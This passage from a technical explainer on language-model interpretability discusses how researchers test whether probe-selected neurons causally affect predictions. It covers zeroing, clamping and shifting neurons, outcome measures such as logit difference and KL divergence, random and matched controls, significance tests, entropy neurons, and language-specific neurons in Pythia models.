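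But a correlation of 0.95 is a lenient standard. An exponential curve that rises sevenfold between −2 and +2 would meet it, with a correlation of about 0.97. Most randomly chosen neurons also have very little influence on any given answer, and a small enough stretch of any smooth curve looks straight. Zhao and colleagues offer this explanation too, noting that the lines were straighter in larger models, where each neuron matters less. A neuron with a strong effect may leave the linear range much sooner, so ±2 is not a safe range for a neuron that a probe has selected.

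Linearity also implies that doubling an activation should add as much to the output as zeroing it removes. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, tried both on GPT-2-XL, an early language model. In one task, the model had to guess a person's gender from an invented name such as "Pelcra" or "Pelcrad", and in another, it had to continue sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because" with the pronoun that people usually choose. The table gives the average lead of the expected word over the alternative, in logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities).

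| Task and neurons | Zeroed | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, top 5 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Names, top 50 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Pronouns, top 5 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| Pronouns, top 50 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.47 |

For names, zeroing and doubling the neurons had roughly equal and opposite effects on the score. For pronouns, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 0.56, but doubling them raised it by 2.87, about five times as much, so the response was far from linear. Zeroing or doubling the same number of random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.03. The tests used only 16 sentences for names and 32 for pronouns, and the model's original preference on names was barely distinguishable from chance.

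Duan and colleagues ranked these neurons by activation times gradient rather than with a probe. This quantity is the slope of the output with respect to the scaling factor s at s = 1. The ranking therefore predicts which neurons will raise the score when doubled, and the results on new sentences mainly confirm that the prediction generalizes. On a third task, matching invented words to round or spiky shapes, GPT-2-XL initially had no reliable preference, and doubling the top neurons didn't create the expected one.

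### Sweeping a single neuron through its values

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, swept one neuron in Llama-2-7B through a range of clamped values. They had trained ordinary linear probes to predict a work's release date from the residual stream, then looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in a similar direction to the probe. One of the neurons they found, in layer 19, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. This method selects neurons by their weights, whereas a sparse probe selects them by their activations.

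The researchers gave the model prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade. They clamped the neuron at every token and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely continuations. Changing this one neuron, out of about 11,000 in its layer, was enough to change the top prediction for a famous song, a film and a book. For comparison, they also clamped nine other neurons in the same layer.

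But it doesn't show that the model normally uses the neuron to work out dates. Gurnee and Tegmark also set the same neuron to zero on Wikipedia articles and listed the ten tokens for which the model's predictions worsened most. Only two were digits in a year, and most of the others belonged to titles, such as "Life" after a mention of a band's third studio album. Knowing the period may well help to guess an album's title, so the list is compatible with the neuron representing time. It is still weak evidence, because any neuron would have a list of ten worst tokens, and they gave no such list for randomly chosen neurons.

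### Moving neurons towards another class

Clamping a neuron at a high value shows whether it can change the output. In a stricter test, researchers choose the intended output in advance and count how often the model produces it. Antverg and Belinkov did this for grammatical properties and compared the results with those from zeroing the same units. Their units were the 768 dimensions of multilingual BERT's hidden state.

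They ranked the dimensions for each property in three ways:

- The Linear ranking trains a linear probe and orders dimensions by the average size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking fits a probe that assumes each dimension follows a bell curve, and repeatedly adds the dimension that improves the probe most.
- The Probeless ranking uses no probe. It scores a dimension by the gap between its class averages, added up over all pairs of classes if there are more than two.

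They first compared the rankings by how well probes could predict a property from the top-ranked dimensions, across nine languages, 13 properties and three layers. The Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of dimensions and the Linear ranking for large ones. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

Then they intervened in English, Spanish and French. At each word that had the property, they shifted the top k dimensions:

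hᵢ ← hᵢ + αᵢ[qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z)]

Here qᵢ(z) is the average value of dimension i over words of class z, such as masculine words, and z′ is the other class. The factor αᵢ is largest for the top-ranked dimension and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked. They tried maximum values of αᵢ from 1 to 12 and settled on 8, because larger values produced more of the intended changes but also more unrelated errors.

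As in amnesic probing, BERT could see the words it had to predict. Antverg and Belinkov counted how often it got a word wrong after the intervention. They also counted "correct lemma, wrong value" errors, in which BERT predicts the right lemma (dictionary form) but changes the attribute being targeted. If the attribute is tense and the word is "makes", then "made" counts, but "make" does not because the tense is the same, and "prepared" does not because the lemma is different.

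For Spanish gender at layer 2, zeroing the top 50 dimensions in the Probeless ranking caused errors on 1 percent of words, none of them the intended error, in which the model predicts the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting the same 50 dimensions towards the other gender caused errors on 49 percent of words, and about three quarters of these errors (37 percent of all words) were the intended kind.

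For most properties, zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 dimensions at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors appeared, BERT tended to predict common words such as "and", and after 600 or 700 dimensions were zeroed it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions produced more of the intended errors than zeroing the highest-ranked ones. A researcher who only zeroed dimensions might have concluded that the rankings were worthless.

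The next table compares the rankings under shifting. Each cell gives the percentage of words in the intended wrong form at the point where adding more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

| Property and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39 (60) | 26 (150) | 38 (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37 (50) | 34 (70) | 34 (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
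| Spanish number, 2 | 28 (110) | 19 (100) | 35 (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26 (50) | 20 (40) | 25 (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29 (50) | 25 (80) | 37 (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29 (50) | 31 (50) | 33 (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26 (130) | 16 (110) | 35 (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which was best at finding small sets for probing, was usually the worst here. Probeless was usually the best or close to it, and often needed the fewest dimensions. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear and Probeless were about equal and Gaussian again did worse. None of the three rankings worked well for some properties, such as English number in multilingual BERT, where the best result at any layer was 17 percent.

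The results support the distinction that Antverg and Belinkov draw between encoded and used information, but the shifts were very large. If a dimension starts at its own class average, a shift with factor α gives a dose of 1 − 2α, so the top-ranked dimension, with α = 8, received a dose of −15. The size of the change may therefore explain part of the difference between the effects of shifting and zeroing.

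Probeless's lead may also come partly from the size of the shift. It ranks dimensions by the gap between class averages, and the intervention moves each dimension in proportion to that gap. For a property with two classes, Probeless therefore selects the dimensions that the intervention will move furthest, which could give it an advantage even if the model used all the dimensions to the same extent. A comparison that shifted every set of dimensions by the same total distance would test this.

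Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, ran a similar test on MLP neurons, with target values closer to normal. They gave Llama-3-8B sums such as "120+16=" and replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a different sum to find the 320 neurons that most affected the answer. Zeroing all 320 cut accuracy from 92.0 percent to 0.3 percent, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 percent.

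Next, they trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the answer from these 320 activations. It was right more than 90 percent of the time, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn an answer ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they set the top 50 neurons for a final 6 to zero and the top 50 for a final 7 to their average activations over all sums ending in 7.

| Digit to change | Neurons changed for each digit | Success (%) |
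|---|---|---|
| Ones | 50 | 81.4 |
| Tens | 50 | 68.1 |
| Hundreds | 100 | 39.0 |

These are averages over all pairs of digits, and success varied widely between pairs. Turning a final 0 into a 2 worked in 95.2 percent of cases, but turning it into a 4 worked in only 29.9 percent. Changes between neighbouring digits generally worked more often. The method was less successful in other models, averaging 49.4 percent for the ones digit in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 42.3 percent in one with 70 billion. In the 8-billion model, setting the neurons for the right digit also corrected 213 of 388 sums with a wrong final digit.

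Du and colleagues tested random neurons only for zeroing, not for the step that sets neurons to target values. The result partly makes up for this, because a random disturbance should produce any given wrong digit, such as 7, only about one time in nine. But their design doesn't show whether removing the signal for 6 is essential or whether the signal for 7 is strong enough without that step.

### Moving a probe without moving the model

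These experiments measured the effect on the model's own prediction. Some recent experiments instead measure a probe's response, which is much easier to change.

Harada and Hamada gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 short statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it to name which of five traits, such as extraversion, each statement described. For each trait, they ranked MLP units by how well their values separated statements about that trait from the rest, much as a probe with one neuron would. They recorded the values before the nonlinear function, so these are not strictly activations. They then raised the top 30 percent of units for a target trait to the 99th percentile and lowered those for the original trait to the 1st percentile.

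When they did this in layer 16, a linear probe on that layer's residual stream switched to the target trait in over 80 percent of cases for some traits. The model's own answers hardly ever switched when they changed units in that layer alone. Changing 30 percent of the units across the whole model shifted the answers in up to about half of cases, but success varied by trait, and the model often switched to the wrong trait, frequently extraversion.

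The gap is unsurprising because the probe reads the altered stream directly, whereas the model's answer changes only if later layers respond. Harada and Hamada suggest that other components may counteract the change. The intervention is so large that even the shifted answers are hard to interpret, especially since Harada and Hamada report no comparison with an equally large random set.

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) applied the sparse-probing method of Gurnee and colleagues to find dimensions of BERT's hidden state that distinguish text by language models from text by people. A sparse probe typically selected between 58 and 85 of 9,216 dimensions, depending on which model had written the text. Blicharz and Grunwald then took the hidden state recorded for a human text and replaced its values in these dimensions with those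 from a machine-written text of the same genre. They measured the effect only by the response of a second probe, trained on all the dimensions.

The second probe's classification changed from human to machine in 1 to 8 percent of cases, depending on the source of the machine-written text. This was 10 to 16 times as often as with the same number of random dimensions. The values were realistic because they came from real texts, and the control was fair. But Blicharz and Grunwald call the selected dimensions "sufficient" to drive the probe's classification, which is a strong word for a change in at most 8 percent of cases. More importantly, BERT itself played no part in the outcome. The result shows that two probes trained on the same data give weight to some of the same dimensions, but it does not show whether BERT uses those dimensions for anything.

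### Readable or relied upon

If intervening on a neuron changes the model's own prediction in the intended way, and does so more than the same intervention on random neurons, this shows that later layers can use the neuron's output. It doesn't show that they rely on it when the model runs normally.

For example, suppose later layers detect French by measuring the residual stream along one direction, and all the neurons together add 50 units in that direction on French text. Our neuron, at its usual activation of 2.5, adds 0.5 of the 50. If a researcher clamps it at 250 on English text, it adds the full 50 units by itself. The model may then switch to French, although the neuron normally supplies only 1 percent of that signal. Almost any neuron whose output vector points partly in that direction would pass this test at a high enough value.

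The best reply is that this objection depends on extreme values. If the researcher sets the neuron to 2.5, the neuron adds 0.5 units, as it does on real French text, so a clear effect at that value is one the neuron's ordinary signal can produce. If the model also predicts French words without otherwise getting worse, general disruption can't explain the effect. Together, these results support the stronger claim that the neuron contributes to the model's normal behaviour.

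The reply also depends on the assumption that the output is equally sensitive to the neuron on English and French text. In the linear formula, raising the neuron from 0 to 2.5 on English text changes the output by 2.5g, where g is the slope on English text. The neuron's contribution on French text is also 2.5 times a slope, but that slope may be different. If many other neurons already signal French, the output may be so close to saturation that changing one neuron makes no difference. This is one possible reason why zeroing had so little effect in multilingual BERT. To check, a researcher can also lower the neuron to its English value on French text.

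By these standards, the arithmetic experiment gives the strongest support. Setting the target neurons to ordinary values changed the output to a digit named in advance, and zeroing the neurons for a digit hurt performance on sums with that digit much more than on others. Shifting neurons in multilingual BERT had similarly specific effects, but used values far outside the normal range. However, Du and colleagues let their classifier choose only among 320 neurons that had already proved causally important, so their result is little evidence of how often a probe that searches the whole model would find such neurons.

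## Measuring the effect and choosing controls

A researcher who changes a neuron's activation has to decide how to measure the change in the model's predictions and what to compare it with. A poor measure can miss a real effect, and a weak comparison can make general damage to the model look like evidence that the neuron matters for a particular concept.

### Outcome measures

A model gives every possible next token a logit z and converts the logits into probabilities:

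p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The table lists the usual measures, where p denotes the intact model's probabilities and q the altered model's. The loss at a position is −log p of the token that actually comes next, in nats if the logarithm is natural. The sum runs over all tokens j.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss | Rise in −log p(next token) | Which other tokens became more likely |
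| Logit difference | z(right answer) − z(wrong answer) | Changes that affect both answers equally |
| Probability | p(right answer) | Large changes in logits when p is close to 0 or 1 |
| KL divergence | Σ p log(p/q), over all tokens | Whether the change helped or hurt, and whether it concerned the concept |
| Rate of changed answers | Share of inputs with a new top answer | Changes in confidence that leave the top answer in place |
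| Task accuracy | Share of inputs answered correctly | The same, and changes that cancel out |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so its contribution to a logit is roughly additive, but its effect on a probability also depends on the other components' contributions. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

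Measuring the effect by probability can even make a component undetectable. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small on the task that Li and Janson used, completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They altered the prompts so that the model no longer favoured the right name, then restored one attention head at a time to its original output. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Earlier work had found two heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name. But on the altered prompts that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring either head could lower that average by at most 0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and missed the threshold of −0.027, whereas both were detected when the effect was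 measured by logit difference.

Counting changed answers has a similar weakness, because it can miss a large effect. On sentences of this kind, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. An intervention that removed 80 percent of that difference would still leave the right name twice as likely, so a typical answer wouldn't change. The fraction of the logit difference that an intervention removes, which is the paper's main measure, is therefore a better guide.

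Accuracy is least informative when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on two tasks. In the copying task, the model saw four words followed by the first three again and had to supply the fourth, which it did 99.5 percent of the time. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers up to 20 and never succeeded, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang instead used the log-probability of the right answer, which could still rise or fall on both tasks.

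### Averages over text

Researchers often report the change in loss averaged over a large sample of text. Suppose a neuron matters at one token in 1,000, and ablating it there raises the loss by 2 nats, which cuts the correct token's probability to about a seventh. The average loss rises by only 0.002 nats. Ablating a neuron that slightly affects every token could raise the average by the same amount, so the average alone can't distinguish the two.

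Increases and decreases in loss can also cancel. If an ablation raises the loss by 1 nat at some tokens and lowers it by 1 nat at equally many others, the average doesn't change. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this, but it doesn't show whether the neuron helps.

The opposite problem occurs when a few extreme cases dominate the average. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without their normalisation layers. On one large collection of text, the biggest altered model had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its average loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original. A very small number of sequences, on which the altered model was extremely overconfident, accounted for the difference in averages.

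When a probe has selected a neuron, the simplest remedy is to report the average and spread of the change separately for tokens where the concept applies and tokens where it doesn't.

### Specificity

An effect is specific if it is larger where the concept applies than elsewhere. The smallest test needs four measurements. In this invented example, a researcher ablates a few French neurons and records the average loss:

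| Text | Intact | Ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.90 | 3.30 | +0.40 |
| English | 2.70 | 2.75 | +0.05 |

The specific effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 nats. But French may be easier to disrupt because the model has seen less of it, so the researcher should repeat all four measurements with random neurons. If the loss then rises by 0.06 on French and 0.05 on English, the random neurons' specific effect is 0.01 nats, and French being easier to disrupt can't explain the 0.35.

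If a neuron is already inactive on English text, zero ablation changes nothing there, so the English row will show no damage whatever the neuron does. The table then shows only that the neuron affects French text in some way. A better test compares two kinds of tokens within French text: those that depend on the language, such as ordinary words, and those that mostly don't, such as digits.

The texts without the concept should otherwise resemble those with it. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, builds such sets for Python code. For the "for" loop, one set of prompts contains real loops, and the other contains the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment or a string, with a similar mix of surrounding code. Wilam designed the sets for reading activations, but they would suit an ablation equally well, because ablating a neuron that only detects the word should have about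 the same effect on both sets.

Huang's heads had a strong effect but failed this test. Ablating one of the five heads most important for copying lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, only 0.139 nats more than the drop on arithmetic. For random sets of five heads, 90 percent of such differences lay between −0.130 and 0.163. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the selected heads were no different from random ones, was 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. If Huang had used accuracy, the arithmetic score could not have fallen, so any damage to copying would have looked specific to copying.

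The replacement value matters here too. Li and Subramani measured a larger specificity gap for their sets of neurons under mean ablation than under zero ablation. The gap was 36.1 percentage points versus 29.4 with one method of ranking neurons, and 30.7 versus 26.8 with another. This difference would be expected if zero ablation does somewhat more general damage.

### Controls from loose to strict

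The loosest control ablates the same number of neurons, chosen at random from the whole model. It accounts for little besides the number of neurons. Most randomly chosen neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, so almost any active neuron will look important by comparison.

Random control neurons give a stricter comparison when they come from the same layers as the selected neurons, because some layers are more sensitive than others. In Huang's experiment, the selected heads had an effect of 0.412 nats, far more than the averages of 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. Huang excluded the selected heads from the same-layer comparison so that they couldn't serve as their own controls.

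A third control matches the size of the disturbance. Ablating one neuron moves the stream by a distance of

|ã − a| × ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. A neuron with a high activation and a long output vector will disturb later layers more than most neurons, whatever it represents. Controls should therefore have a similar product at the same tokens. If several neurons are ablated together, the length of their summed change is what needs matching, because their output vectors may partly cancel.

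Researchers have done this mainly with features of sparse autoencoders. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to a control set until removing them would change the stream by about the same distance as removing the selected features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature that responds to a single token with five random features of similar size at the same positions in Gemma-2-2B. The single-token features did more damage. The paper measures this advantage with a rank correlation, which is 0 if neither group tends to do more damage and 1 if the selected features always do. The correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 for the quarter of features with the lowest activations and 0.69 to 0.83 for the quarter with the highest. The advantage therefore grew with size, but size can't be the whole explanation, since even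 the weakest features tended to do more damage than their controls.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, adds two useful variations. The first is to ablate the neurons with the largest weights, to test whether large weights alone explain the collapse. The second is to ablate more and more random neurons until the damage is comparable to that from ablating the selected neurons. The number of random neurons needed measures the selected neurons' importance.

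The strictest control ablates neurons that the probe left out but whose activations closely follow those of the selected neurons. These neurons are active on the same tokens, so ablating them disturbs the model in the same places. If this does as much damage as ablating the selected neurons, the probe's choice among similar neurons was arbitrary. The selected neurons may still matter, because the whole group may carry a signal that the model uses. A researcher who ran only this control could wrongly dismiss the whole group.

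The number of random sets limits how small a p-value can be. If k of B random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, the usual estimate is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Huang drew 1,000 and none matched the selected heads, so p was about 0.001. Testing 20 concepts should produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects for this, but each concept then needs about 400 random sets for p to fall below it. Huang's draws took little compute, since each reused effects already measured for single heads. Ablating neurons together requires a new run for every random set, because their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate ones.

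None of these controls helps if the code changes the wrong numbers. Huang found an existing program that was meant to zero one attention head but applied the zeros after the model had mixed all the heads' outputs. Its estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and none of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the correct top five. The same mistake with an MLP neuron would be to zero a coordinate of the layer's output, which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer.

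### Separate data for selection and testing

If a researcher ranks thousands of neurons by their effect on some text and then reports the top neurons' effect on the same text, the figure will be too high, because some of those neurons reached the top partly by luck. Huang avoided this by choosing the five heads on 100 copying examples and measuring their effect on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so luck played little part in that case.

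The bias from selecting neurons and measuring their effect on the same data is smaller with a sparse probe, because the probe selects neurons by their activations rather than their effects. The bias returns if the researcher tries several layers, values of k or replacement values and reports the combination with the largest effect. The researcher should make all those choices, and compute the averages for mean ablation, on the selection data. Ideally, the test text also comes from a different source. A probe trained on French encyclopedia articles may have found neurons for encyclopedia articles rather than for French, and testing on more such articles wouldn't reveal this.

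### Checking that the output stays coherent

An intervention that breaks the model can look like a success. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can happen when the effect is measured by the logit difference. General damage pushes all the model's predictions towards equality, so if the model strongly favoured one answer at first, the other appears to gain. The next table shows invented log-probabilities for an English prompt after two attempts to clamp French neurons.

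| Run | French word | English word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −9 | −1 | −8 |
| Moderate value | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Extreme value | −10 | −9 | −1 |

The moderate and extreme values both shrink the difference from −8 to −1. With the moderate value, the French word becomes about 400 times as likely. With the extreme value, it becomes less likely than before, and the model puts nearly all its probability on other tokens. Checking each answer's log-probability separately is enough to tell the two cases apart.

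A drop in accuracy needs a similar check, because a model that outputs only punctuation also gets every question wrong. It helps to record the kinds of wrong answers, as Antverg and Belinkov did when they counted words with the right dictionary form but the wrong tense. Researchers can also measure the loss on unrelated text and, if the model generates long answers, read a sample of them for repetition and broken grammar.

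### A significance example

Suppose a model answers 500 questions before and after an ablation. All the numbers here are invented. Thirty answers turn from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 12 answers, or 2.4 percentage points. The other 452 questions stay right or stay wrong and reveal nothing about the direction of the effect. If the ablation had no tendency either way, the 48 changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

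(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The same fall in accuracy can come with very different p-values:

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall (points) | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 18 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 13 | 1 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 300 | 180 | 2.4 | 30.0 | below 0.0001 |

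The last row is very strong evidence of a small effect, but the low p-value doesn't make a 2.4-point effect important. A p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that the ablation had no effect. McNemar's test also compares the ablated model only with the intact one, so the researcher still needs to ablate random neurons to show that these neurons matter more than others.

Researchers often repeat a run with several random seeds, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) does with five. Suppose five runs on the same 500 questions each give 30 changes in one direction and 18 in the other. Pooling them gives 150 and 90, a statistic of 15 and a p-value of about 0.0001. But if the same questions change every time, the four extra runs add no information about the ablation's effect on new questions. The safe method is to average the runs for each question and treat the question as the unit of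 analysis. The same applies to tokens from one passage, which tend to be easy or hard together.

### Direct and total effects

A neuron's output can affect the prediction directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing what later layers compute. To measure the direct effect, a researcher ablates the neuron but holds every later layer's output at its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change in the prediction when later layers recompute their outputs after the ablation. If the total effect is much larger than the direct effect, the neuron works mainly through later layers. If it is smaller, later layers offset part of the direct effect.

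Even a neuron in the last layer can affect the model's predictions indirectly, through the final normalisation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a last-layer neuron in a medium-sized GPT-2 model with one of the longest output vectors. Its output affected the logits more uniformly than any other neuron's, so it seemed to do almost nothing. Yet clamping it at high values made the model's predictions much less confident, while hardly changing the rank of the right token. The controls were 20 neurons drawn at random from the last two layers, after excluding the tenth with the longest output vectors, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect any long output vector would have had.

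In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how these "entropy neurons" operate. (Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens.) Just before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by its standard deviation, s. An entropy neuron writes in directions that barely affect the logits directly, but it increases s, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 98 percent. If the neuron doubles s, the logits become 2 and 0, and the first token remains the most likely but its probability falls to 88 percent.

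To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation a with its mean μ, which changes the final stream from h to h′ = h + (μ − a)w. They then computed the loss L twice, once letting s respond to the change and once keeping its original value:

total effect = average of |L(h / s) − L(h′ / s′)|

direct effect = average of |L(h / s) − L(h′ / s)|

Here s′ is the standard deviation of h′. The formulas omit the centring of the stream, which the model applies in both cases. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is 1 − direct/total. This definition of "direct" is narrower than the usual one, which lets the normalisation change.

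They measured the total and direct effects of six entropy neurons and 100 random last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small, on 25,600 tokens of web text. The two effects were about equal for the random neurons, but the total effect was much larger for the entropy neurons, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. The entropy neurons' output vectors lay almost entirely within about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and these dimensions barely affect the logits directly. The normalisation accounted for about 80 percent of the effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma models, so other mechanisms must contribute in those models.

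To see what these neurons do on ordinary text, Stolfo and colleagues also capped one of them at its mean activation, which removes only its unusually high values. The loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose sharply where it was confidently wrong, so the neuron acts as a hedge against confident errors. These effects would partly cancel in an average of signed changes, which is a good reason for the absolute values in the formulas. When the input repeated a passage of 100 tokens, the model became very confident during the repetition, and capping the neuron cut the entropy of its predictions by up to a further 70 percent.

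Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism independently with their models without normalisation, where s is constant. They mean-ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium on 1,000 sequences. The loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the version without normalisation. Fine-tuning alone might have weakened the neurons, so they also fine-tuned a copy that kept its normalisation. The effect was smaller in that copy than in the original, but it didn't disappear.

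A researcher who judged entropy neurons by accuracy or by changed answers would probably call them unimportant. So would a researcher who multiplied the neurons' output vectors by the logit weights, a common shortcut for estimating direct effects that treats s as fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared the shortcut's estimates for attention heads in GPT-2 small with the effects they measured when s could change. The average error was about half the size of the average effect.

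## Neurons for languages and programming languages

Real models contain neurons like the French neuron in the examples so far. Gurnee and colleagues found several with sparse probes and then ablated them. Language neurons are now the best-documented example of neurons that a probe can find and that also affect the model's predictions.

### French, Go code and patents

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes its output a noisy signal for any one of them. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find neurons dedicated to the language of a text, because knowing the language helps to predict almost every token. They probed the Pythia models for three kinds of context, each with nine classes: the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub source files, and the collection in the training data that a passage came from, such as Wikipedia or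 the US Patent Office.

To check that the best neurons didn't respond to something narrower, such as French nouns, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations at every token. They found neurons that were active almost only in French, in Go code or in patents. For example, one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use it. The neurons didn't match the human concepts perfectly. Many code neurons were inactive in comments, and the French neuron also responded to French names in text in other languages.

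They then set one neuron at a time to zero at every token and measured the loss in each context. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8 percent on average in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest, which has 6.9 billion. The loss in other contexts barely changed.

Suppose the loss on French before ablation is 3 nats per token in the small model and 2 nats in the large one. With these percentages, the ablation adds 0.24 nats in the small model, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by about a fifth. In the large model it adds 0.004 nats, which cuts that probability by less than half a percent.

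The lack of damage in other contexts is weak evidence, since zero ablation hardly changes a neuron that is already inactive there. The 8 percent is more informative because it shows that the small model predicts French less well without this neuron. But Gurnee and colleagues compared contexts rather than neurons, so the result doesn't show how much damage ablating an equally active neuron of another kind would have done.

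Sparse probes also found neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Gurnee and colleagues ablated these neurons while the model classified people by these properties, but this had very little effect. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, so that the neurons merely respond to it, or that other neurons carry the same information.

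### Why one neuron matters less in a larger model

The small model has 12,288 neurons and the large one 524,288, about 43 times as many. The effect of ablating one neuron is about 40 times smaller in the large model. This may suggest, but does not establish, that a language neuron's importance is inversely proportional to the number of neurons in the model.

Two models are too few to establish such a law. The percentages are also rounded, so the true ratio of the effects could be between about 30 and 57. Each percentage is relative to the model's own loss, which is usually lower in a larger model, so the gap would be wider in nats. The two neurons also aren't counterparts, since the researchers selected a neuron separately in each model. Repeating the ablation with several French neurons in each of the seven Pythia models would test the law much better.

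That said, a drop this large needs an explanation, and there are at least three candidates.

The first is that larger models may have more specialised neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and all-caps shouting online. French may be divided among several neurons in the same way. Each neuron would still matter, but at fewer tokens, so it would have little effect on the average loss.

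Redundancy would also shrink the effect of ablating a neuron. If several neurons carry the same signal for French, the model can still use the others.

The last possible explanation is that, with more neurons adding to the residual stream, a single neuron supplies a smaller part of the total signal for French, even if no other neuron duplicates it. Under all three explanations, later layers could reduce the measured effect further by compensating for the ablated neuron.

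These explanations predict different ablation results, though more than one may be right. If each neuron handles different cases, ablating one should raise the loss sharply at a few tokens and hardly at all elsewhere. If the neurons are redundant, ablating several together should raise the loss by much more than the sum of their separate effects. If each neuron simply contributes less, the increase from ablating them together should be close to that sum.

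Some evidence for redundancy exists, though it comes from features of sparse autoencoders. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating the top two features for a language raised the loss much more in that language than in others. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several French features together damaged French more than their separate effects would predict, while other languages showed no such effect. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would a loss that rises faster as the disturbance grows.

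Gurnee and colleagues found that, on average, probes needed fewer neurons to recognise a programming language in larger models. A neuron may therefore have a higher F1 score in a larger model even though the model depends on it less.

### The German neuron

A neuron's importance can also change during training. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed a German neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They could probe and ablate the same neuron at different stages because Pythia's developers had saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training.

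For every neuron, they recorded 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text. They fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 of these and computed its F1 score on the rest. Neuron 669 in layer 3 (L3N669) had the highest score. They ablated it by setting it to its average activation on English text instead of zero. On German text this is a dose of about −1 on average, because it replaces the neuron's German value with its English average.

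| Checkpoint | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 10 | The model's loss falls sharply on both languages, and many German neurons appear |
| 13 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.90 |
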